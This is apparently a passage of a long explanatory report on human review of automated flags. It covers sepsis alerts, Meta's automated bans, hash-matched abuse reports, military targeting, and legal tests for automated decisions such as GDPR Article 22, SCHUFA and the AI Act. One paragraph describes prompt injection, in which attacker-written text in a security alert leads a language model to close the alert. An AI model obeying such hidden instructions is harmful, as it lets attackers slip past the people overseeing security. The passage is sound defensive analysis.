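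*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The detector raised alerts in 18% of them but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. These patients, whom an alert could most clearly have helped, made up about one in 38 hospitalisations with alerts.

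Part of the trouble was that the detector had learned from doctors' behaviour, and an alert that depends on a doctor's suspicion gives that doctor little new information. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the detector's apparent success rate of 87% fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

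Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts while it ran silently, so alerts couldn't influence staff.

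| Study | Sepsis cases flagged | Precision, counting each hospital stay once | Alerts per correct one, counting repeated alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, version 1 | 33% | 12% | Not in the published summary |
| Wong and colleagues, version 2 | 60%, fixed by the researchers | 13% to 26% | 21 to 35 (sepsis within 12 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues, version 2 | 62% | 14.5% | About 25 (sepsis within 8 hours) |

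The new version is clearly better. When Wong and colleagues compared both versions at the same sensitivity in the same hospitals, the old one's precision was only 7% to 14%. The new version also typically gave a warning 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. But most of its alerts were still false. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged across hospitals from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more patients.

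Precision looks very different when it is counted per patient than when it is counted per alert. A patient who sets off ten alerts counts once in the per-patient figure but ten times in the per-alert figure, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to stop responding to alarms because so many are false or irrelevant. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review of hospital alert systems, cites research in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings. It also cites a finding that staff paid less attention to each alert as the number per patient rose. One academic hospital's system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts.

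At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. Most of the alerts were probably false, so the low rate alone doesn't prove that staff were careless, but they may not have picked the right ones to answer. If they answered a random 13%, they would respond to only about 13% of the real cases that were flagged. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), clinicians said sepsis pop-ups were rarely accurate and rarely told them anything new.

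Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to reduce fatigue. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, which greatly reduced the total but left precision low. Tuttle and colleagues found a more serious problem. Muting made the detector worse at ranking patients who were about to develop sepsis above those who weren't. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and muting then hides the alert that comes just before they fall ill. Their study, at Tufts, used a version that Epic had not tuned to the local patients, so muting might lower a tuned version's score less.

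Sepsis alerts can still be useful. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency-department studies in which alert systems were associated with 19% lower mortality. Johns Hopkins University developed another detector, TREWS, with nurses and intensive-care doctors, and it reduced sepsis deaths in a trial at several sites. TREWS differs from Epic's detector in its training data and target as well as in how it fits into the ward's routine, so the design process may not fully explain the difference in results. Wong and colleagues suggest that bedside nurses or short team meetings could sort true alerts from false ones. That would add a quick human check before a doctor has to stop other work, though nurses would need time for it too.

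### How the FDA treats urgent decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, treats a lack of time as a reason to examine software more closely. It issued its latest guidance on the subject, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January. By law, software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four criteria, so the FDA's device requirements don't apply to it. The fourth criterion is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on the recommendation itself.

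Under the guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet that criterion. The FDA reasons that the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the advice, and that urgency increases automation bias. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from ordinary medical information, but if the same software predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours, it remains a device under the FDA's oversight.

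When a doctor can't realistically check the detector, the FDA's approach makes the manufacturer answer for its safety. It doesn't ban urgent alerts or require a slower review. The guidance isn't binding, however, and it is vague about which alerts count as urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still hasn't defined "time critical". A sepsis alert would probably qualify because hours matter, but a warning that a patient may deteriorate over the next week is harder to classify.

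### Account bans on Facebook and Instagram

Social media companies have far more flags than reviewers, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has chosen to automate much of the review. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It said people would keep "a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

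Even when people have a key role, they may not read every appeal. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, learned in March that Meta had marked her accounts for deletion for alleged fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected her appeal and told her she couldn't request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes her appeal as automated. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals.

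Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says older tools had banned the five accounts the *New York Times* raised with it, so those cases aren't evidence against the new tools. But if staff were wrong in 10% of reviews, the new tools would still be wrong in 8.7%, or 87,000 of every million. The 13% figure also doesn't count wrongful bans separately from less harmful mistakes, such as leaving up a rude comment.

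In June, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, ruled on a permanent account ban for the first time. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), it agreed that Meta should have banned a user who posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. But Meta had not reviewed the threats promptly, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board received more than 750 public comments, mostly from users who didn't understand their bans or thought them wrong. Many said that no human seemed to oversee the decisions, or even the appeals. These comments can't establish an error rate, because people with a grievance are the most likely to write in. The Board called on platforms to prioritise human review in borderline cases.

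Human review doesn't solve every problem, even when reviewers have plenty of time. On 2 December, the Oversight Board announced a case in which a human reviewer's finding led to an account being banned. According to the Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), the account had posted nothing except a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. A reviewer who sees only a picture, a name and a short description has little evidence of what the user intends to do.

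### Reports of child-abuse images that nobody has viewed

Technology companies sometimes report a user to the authorities without anyone looking at the file. The D.C. Circuit (2026) explains that US law requires companies to report any suspected child sexual abuse material they discover to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit clearinghouse that makes the reports available to the police. Many of these reports begin with hash matching, in which software turns an uploaded file into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images.

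A Google employee sometimes opens a matched file before the company reports it. At other times Google skips this step, because a match suggests that an employee has already seen the same or a very similar image. Each report states whether anyone opened the file, according to a court opinion published by FindLaw. A report on an unopened file therefore still usually relies on a human judgement about an earlier copy. If that person misclassified the image, the software would repeat the mistake for every later copy.

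American courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open such a file. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Under the private search doctrine, police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant but may not go beyond it. The dispute is about whether a software match counts as a search of the file's contents.

| Courts of appeals | Does a hash match count as a private search of the file? | Consequence for police |
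|---|---|---|
| Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits | Yes | They may open the matched file without a warrant |
| Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits | No | They generally need a warrant to open it |

The Eleventh Circuit joined the first group in July 2026. *CA11* (2026), a summary of the ruling, lists the courts on each side. The case concerned Richard Brillhart, whose email accounts Yahoo and Google had flagged independently. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) observed that the clearinghouse receives the file, its hash and its category whether an employee opens the file or a hash match flags it.

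The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021) shows why other judges disagree. Neither Google nor the clearinghouse had opened the defendant's email attachments. An officer opened them without a warrant, then applied for warrants to search the man's home and account using detailed descriptions that the match alone could not have provided. The Second Circuit accepted that a match may well justify a warrant, but held that it doesn't replace one.

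In March 2026, the Fourth Circuit ruled in *United States v. Lowers* that local police in Virginia had violated the Fourth Amendment by opening such files, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week March 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026). But the court didn't exclude the evidence that followed, and the conviction stood, Lexipol reports. In a Wisconsin case, the state's justice department was the first to view the video, which nobody at Snapchat or the clearinghouse had opened. Wisconsin's supreme court held that police had not gone beyond the private search, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026).

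If a warrant were required, a judge would have to approve the search before anyone opened a flagged file. The judge would still have to rely largely on the match, so the protection would depend on how well the warrant application explains how the software works and who classified the original image.

### Reviewing military targets in seconds

The most serious allegations of hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into an AI system called Lavender. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said the army had relied heavily on it early in the war, when it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The officers said the main check was whether the person was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong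 in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said its information systems were tools for analysts, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements.

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking whether each target was a man would find only the errors that involved women. At 20 seconds per target, one officer would need about 206 hours to review the whole list. If the military's account is right, the analysts should have spent much longer on each target. Records of how long they spent and which evidence they opened would help settle the dispute.

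Santoro notes in a Modern War Institute article that a US Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't specify where or how people must exercise it. His case against last-second overrides is strongest when an attack is already under way. But as the officers described it, the hurry in Gaza came largely from the number of names on a list. Commanders can relieve that kind of pressure by approving fewer targets or assigning more analysts.

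### When is it better to stop a case first and review it later?

A provisional hold stops a case until a person has reviewed it, as a compromise between acting at once and waiting. Meta told Brazil's electoral court in October that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, according to Wallace.

A hold makes sense if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm of delaying an innocent person:

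p × L > (1 − p) × h × T

As in the earlier rule for reviews, p is the chance that the case is dangerous and L is the loss avoided. Here, h is the harm each hour of delay does to an innocent person, and T is the number of hours until a decision. Suppose a 6,000-euro transfer has a 1% chance of fraud, a hold would save the whole amount, and each hour of delay costs an honest customer 5 euros. The expected saving is 60 euros, so the bank can justify holding the transfer for about 12 hours. If the fraud team doesn't work at weekends and the hold lasts 60 hours, the expected harm to honest customers is about five times the expected saving.

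Harm doesn't always build up evenly. A worker whose bank freezes their wages on Monday may barely notice until Friday, when they can't pay the rent. Releasing the money the next week doesn't undo an eviction notice or a missed meal. Holding a prescription or a hospital transfer can do permanent damage much sooner. For suspected sepsis, the sensible provisional step is usually to act, such as by ordering a blood test, while a doctor works out whether the alert is right.

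Even a short hold can cause most of the harm. On 17 October, Meta's automated protections wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, during a national day of action. Organisers said the account was down for about 90 minutes at the height of the events. A promise of human review within two hours would not have helped. An organisation can prepare by assigning a reviewer in advance to accounts with a known event or deadline.

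The type of hold also matters. The Oversight Board found that Instagram had few options between blocking live broadcasts and banning a user permanently, and suggested making an account read-only for a set period. That would stop new threats while letting the user keep their contacts and messages. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* urges platforms to weigh the rights and risks of everyone affected before restricting an account during an appeal. For example, a restriction may be essential to someone receiving death threats even though it would be unfair to a shopkeeper who was wrongly accused.

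Holding cases also doesn't add reviewers. If the twenty reviewers spend ten minutes on each of 10,000 held cases, the last person waits about two weeks, even if no new cases arrive. The organisation must choose what happens when a deadline passes without a review. If the software releases the case, an attacker can get through just by waiting, but if it refuses the case, the flag has decided the outcome without any human review.

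### When the second reviewer is also an AI

Some organisations now have a language model review the detector's flags before people do. At a bank, the model might read a customer's history and close alerts that have an innocent explanation. For a company's security team, it might compare a suspicious login with the employee's travel plans.

This can give people the time they need to review each case. Suppose the model closes 90% of the 9,800 harmless cases in the earlier example, but also 5% of the 200 dangerous ones. People then receive the remaining 1,170 cases and can spend about six minutes on each instead of 43 seconds, but no person sees the ten dangerous cases that the model closed.

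There is little public evidence on whether real systems perform this well. Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes concerns content moderation, and a model that recognises fraudulent posts may not recognise money laundering. Banks also rarely learn whether an alert they closed involved a real crime. They can measure how often a model agrees with their analysts, but a model that repeats the analysts' mistakes would score well on this measure.

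A second reviewer is most useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the detector. If the detector flags a café owner for large cash deposits, a language model that reads the same records may confirm the flag for the same reason. If the model confirmed half of the false flags instead of 10%, people would receive 5,090 cases and have 85 seconds for each. They might also trust those flags more, because two systems seemed to agree.

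Research on language models gives some reason to worry that one model will repeat another's mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Many detectors aren't language models, so their errors may overlap less with a language model's. But the overlap could be large where one language model checks another, as may happen when a platform automates both its bans and its appeals.

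An organisation can test for this by giving the second system a mixture of the detector's known false flags and other harmless cases. If the second system calls 50% of the false flags suspicious but only 10% of the other cases, its errors probably overlap with the detector's. Some difference is natural because flagged cases often look odd to anyone, so the organisation should also give the mixture to people who can't see the flags. If they clear most of the false flags that the second system confirms, the overlap is more likely to come from something the two systems share.

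A security alert may contain text that an attacker wrote, such as an email or a file name, and a language model may follow instructions hidden in it. An attacker who finds wording that makes the model close an alert can reuse it until somebody checks the closed alerts. People should therefore review a random sample of the alerts the model closes, with extra checks on the kinds where one miss would do serious harm.

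## When does the law treat a flag as a decision?

A reviewer who confirms nearly every flag may have little effect on what happens to people. The applicable law determines whether those people gain any legal rights as a result. Legislators and courts have written several tests for when a machine's output counts as a decision, and the same flag can count as a decision under one test but not another.

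Suppose a lender buys a fraud score from an outside company. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the lender's software flags every loan application that scores 80 or more. A clerk with the authority to approve any flagged application looks at each one for about a minute and refuses 98 of every 100. One refused applicant is a nurse whose three house moves in two years made her records look like those of someone using a false identity. She wants to know why the lender refused her and wants somebody to review her application.

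### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

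Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company can't escape Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the machine's output without any real influence on the result. The authorities thereby rejected the most extreme version of an argument based on the word "solely", which seems to help the lender because a clerk handles every refusal. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that one could argue Article 22 doesn't apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an algorithm's recommendation.

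Courts have ruled similarly. A review of case law by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found that processing can count as "solely automated" even when a human is involved (FPF (2022)). In April 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

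In the leading judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice focused on the score instead of the clerk and interpreted Article 22 for the first time. The judgment is usually called the SCHUFA case, after the German credit-scoring company involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

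The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. The Court held that it is one when a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned in three steps:

1. "Decision" is a broad term that can include the result of a calculation about a person's ability to pay.
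2. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. The score affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic. The bank might have to explain the refusal but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Two companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

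The nurse's position is much like OQ's. The lender refuses 98% of flagged applicants, so the outside company's score probably counts as an automated decision. The clerk's minute of review doesn't change this, because on the Court's reasoning the decision took place before the file reached the clerk. The score may still be lawful, since the GDPR's preamble expressly allows laws that authorise automated decisions to monitor fraud, with safeguards that include the right to human intervention.

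### What the judgment left unclear

The Court gave no figure for "strongly" and no method of proving it. It needed neither, because the Wiesbaden court's question had already described the lender's reliance as strong. The finding about refusals also measures agreement rather than influence, and the court trials with hidden risk scores showed that the two can differ greatly.

Suppose another lender has a more careful clerk, who spends twenty minutes on each flagged application, calls the applicant and checks the documents. This lender's detector is nearly always right, so the clerk also refuses 98 of every 100 flagged applications. The judgment supports two readings of this case. On one, the refusal rate alone is enough to make the score the decision again. On the other, the score may not be the decision if the lender can point to what the clerk found out independently.

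In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot raises a further difficulty. If one bank refuses everyone below a certain score and another treats the same score as one factor among many, the score would be a decision only at the first bank. But a scoring company has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it can't know how each buyer will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision. That would be simpler, but it would extend the strict rules to scores that barely affect anyone.

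It is also unclear how a scoring company would provide the human intervention that Article 22 calls for. Its staff could correct the nurse's address history and recalculate the score, but they couldn't give her the loan.

Finally, the judgment concerned two separate companies. A lender that builds its own detector can explain how it works, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. Two weeks later, however, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning within one organisation. The country's employment service used an algorithm to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work, and its advisers had the final say on support. The Austrian court held that the estimate could be an automated decision if it largely determined what the advisers did, and sent the case back to a lower court to establish whether it did.

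In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what people are entitled to learn about such decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the scoring company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

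The nurse could use this ruling to find out that her changes of address had raised her score, but a fraudster could use the same explanation to learn which details to fake. Sending disputed information to a regulator or court first reduces this risk, though any useful explanation will reveal something about how the detector works.

### Will Article 22 change?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Commission's version would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The permitted cases would stay much the same, but a prohibition makes it clearer that the company has to justify any exception.

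According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a compromise text from April keeps the prohibition. The text would also clarify that a company can use the contract exception without showing that only software could have made the decision. The lender could therefore rely on the exception even though its clerks can assess loan applications themselves, but it would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract.

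Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but talks on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position (White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament should reach one in February. Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 applies. The April compromise deals mainly with when an automated decision is allowed, so it wouldn't by itself undo the SCHUFA ruling on what counts as one.

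### Five complications in multi-stage systems

Two years before SCHUFA, in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Binns and Veale examined how Article 22 applies when a case passes through several stages, some automatic and some human. They identify five complications and argue that courts and regulators will struggle to find clear, fair and consistent interpretations. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who reviewed the paper for the online journal Jotwell, considers the fifth perhaps the most significant.

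The first complication is that some people may get no human input even though most do. Suppose clerks review 900 flagged applications a month, while software refuses another 100 that score above 95 fully automatically. The lender could truthfully say that people decide 90% of flagged cases, and a regulator who assessed the system as a whole might miss the other 100 applicants. It therefore makes more sense to apply Article 22 to each applicant.

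It can also be hard to tell which step was the decision. In the nurse's case, the outside company chose how much weight to give a change of address, the lender's risk manager set the threshold at 80, and the clerk clicked "refuse". A court could reasonably treat any of these steps as the decision, except perhaps the threshold, which the manager set before the nurse applied. The choice matters because it determines which company must explain the decision and offer safeguards. SCHUFA settled this for scores that lenders rely on heavily, but not for the many systems in which influence is spread more evenly across the steps.

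The third question is whether potential effects count, or only actual ones. If the lender flags a second applicant and the clerk approves the loan the same afternoon, the flag has done that applicant little harm, though it could have led the clerk to refuse the loan. If only actual effects counted, nobody would know whether the safeguards applied until after the decision.

SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined official records to find people at higher risk of committing welfare fraud, and it submitted risk reports that could lead to an investigation. In 2020, a Dutch court struck down the SyRI legislation under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court considered a risk report to have a significant effect on the person, though not a legal one. The court therefore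 treated the report as serious regardless of what any investigator did next, and the report's effect was a relevant factor in its ruling. But it declined to rule on whether the reports were automated decisions under Article 22.

Early stages can also rule out outcomes that a person might have chosen later. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring system in which software extracts information from CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and produces a shortlist. Recruiters make the final decision. If 1,000 people apply and the shortlist has 20 names, the recruiters can't hire any of the other 980, however carefully they consider those 20.

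Lastly, looking only at the final step can hide the influence of earlier ones. In Hildebrandt's example, software infers how much a customer is willing to pay, and a person then uses that inference to make a decision about insurance. The person might choose freely between the options on the screen without knowing that the software had priced them for this customer. A regulator who examined only that choice would find a human decision, and would have to look at how the software arrived at the options to find the unfairness.

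These problems are especially common in public administration, where several agencies may handle one file. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) studies automated systems in migration and asylum and criticises the GDPR's and AI Act's definitions on similar grounds.

### What must a human review involve?

Another EU law, the Passenger Name Record Directive, requires a person to check every flag individually. Airlines send booking data to a police unit in each country, and software flags matches with watchlists or with criteria that describe suspicious travel patterns. The authorities may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the automatic result alone. The Court of Justice has explained what the human review must achieve.

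A Belgian human rights group challenged the country's version of these rules. In case C-817/19, decided in June 2022, the Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The review mattered because, according to Commission figures, at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false positives. The detector's precision was therefore at most about 17%.

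The Court required the police units to give their reviewers clear, objective criteria for checking whether a match was correct and non-discriminatory. If a review doesn't produce a reasonable suspicion that the passenger is involved in terrorism or serious crime, the unit may not pass on the result. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion. The units must also keep records so that others can check the reviews.

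The Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention. If nobody can tell why the software flagged a passenger, the reviewer can't assess the reason and the passenger can't effectively challenge it in court.

The nurse's clerk would fail this test because the clerk has a score without reasons, has no criteria for rejecting it, and doesn't have to find independent grounds for suspicion. The careful clerk might pass. But the ruling interprets the passenger-data directive and doesn't apply to lenders. It is most useful as a model for legislators because it sets a standard for the quality of the review, whereas the SCHUFA test depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score.

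### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the companies that build and use "high-risk" AI systems, without first establishing who made a decision. Many of these systems only advise a person. Annex III lists the uses that can make a stand-alone system high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and some police work.

The nurse would get little help from it. Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so the lender's detector probably isn't high-risk. That would change if a public authority had used a similar score to decide whether she was eligible for housing benefit, because Annex III also covers eligibility for essential public benefits.

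The authority might then rely on Article 6(3), which exempts some Annex III systems that don't pose a significant risk, including because they don't materially influence the outcome. The exemption covers systems that do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
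- carry out a preparatory task for an assessment.

Article 6(3) never exempts a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or behaviour. A fraud score about an individual applicant does this, so the benefits authority couldn't use the exemption for preparatory tasks, however carefully its clerks assessed each case afterwards. Software that only checked whether the nurse had attached all the required documents could probably qualify. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on these classifications.

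Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules give people the means to disagree with a flag, but don't limit how often they can confirm one. A clerk with good training, a clear screen and an override button could still confirm 98% of flags after reviewing each for a minute. A regulator might conclude that such oversight wasn't effective, but the Act sets no threshold for confirmation rate or review time.

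Overseers also need information that their own organisation may not have. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank to turn the Act's duties into questions for developers of hiring systems. They found that a developer who builds on another company's language model may be unable to get the technical details needed to show that the system complies. The employer using the finished system then has trouble overseeing it. Similarly, in SCHUFA, the bank that dealt with the applicant didn't know how the score worked.

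The strictest requirement, Article 14(5), covers systems that identify people remotely from faces or other physical features. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. That could remove the protection in some of the cases where a false match does the most harm.

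None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follow in August 2028. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the duties begin, unless their developers later change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

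### The UK: meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Articles 22A to 22D have since replaced Article 22 there, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* confirms. Parliament made the change in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new articles took effect in February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision. The ICO's *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?* already defined solely automated decisions this way, but the test is now in the statute, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

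Both clerks refuse 98% of flagged applicants, but probably only the careful clerk's involvement is meaningful, because the hurried clerk adds nothing to a decision that profiling has already largely determined. The UK test therefore depends on the work the person does, while the SCHUFA test depends mainly on the effect of the score. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it.

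The EU prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies. The UK now generally allows them, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. It still places tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A British lender could therefore refuse the nurse automatically, without the clerk, provided that a person reconsidered the case when she asked. That might serve her better than having a clerk spend a minute confirming the flag, if she knows she can ask and the reviewer has time to investigate.

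### American tests

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. Under the memorandum, an AI system is "high-impact" when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards for these systems, including testing before use, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

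A principal basis needn't be the only basis. If the hurried clerk worked for a federal benefits agency, the score would very likely count as a principal basis, despite the human review. If the careful clerk worked there, the agency could argue that the phone call and documents were the principal basis. The memorandum doesn't cover private lenders.

Virginia's legislature gave the same phrase a much narrower meaning in a 2025 AI bill, which defined "principal basis" as using an output without human review or meaningful consideration by a person. The governor vetoed the bill. The phrase means little on its own, because a clerk's involvement could take a system outside the Virginia definition but not necessarily outside the federal one.

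Colorado's AI Act of 2024 set a much broader test. It covered any AI output that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision about matters such as lending, housing or employment, meaning a factor that assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. By that definition, a score matters if it could have changed the result, even if the clerk did most of the work. Legislators tried to rewrite the Act in 2025, then postponed it to the end of June 2026, so its wording is useful as an example but is not a safe guide to current duties in Colorado.

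California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that resemble the UK approach. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The nurse's clerk has the authority but doesn't do the analysis, so under the rules the score would substantially replace the clerk's decision-making. Companies must comply from 1 January 2027. But the state's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that lenders hold under federal financial privacy rules, so a loan applicant may not benefit.

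Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, the law applies when an employer relies only on the tool's output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. In principle, an employer can therefore avoid the law by giving a score the same weight as an interview.

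The oldest American test, in the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, may help the nurse most. A lender that refuses an applicant "in whole or in part" because of a consumer report must notify the applicant. A consumer report is information about a person that a specialised agency supplies for purposes such as lending. If the fraud score came from such an agency as part of a report, the lender would have to tell the nurse which agency supplied it, however long the clerk had spent on her case, and she could dispute errors in her file. The rule wouldn't apply if the lender had calculated the score from its own records.

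Genicot points out that the same Act makes credit reporting agencies disclose a consumer's credit score and the key factors that lowered it, whatever lenders later do with the score, so nobody has to establish whether the score was a decision. But this gives consumers information, not a right to a human decision, and it is unlikely to cover a specialised fraud score in the same way.

### Three clerks and seven tests

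Suppose there is also a sceptical clerk, who investigates as thoroughly as the careful one but has a worse detector and refuses only 60% of flagged applicants. The table gives the likely result under each test, assuming the test covers the clerk's organisation.

| Test | Hurried clerk, refuses 98% | Careful clerk, refuses 98% | Sceptical clerk, refuses 60% | In force on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
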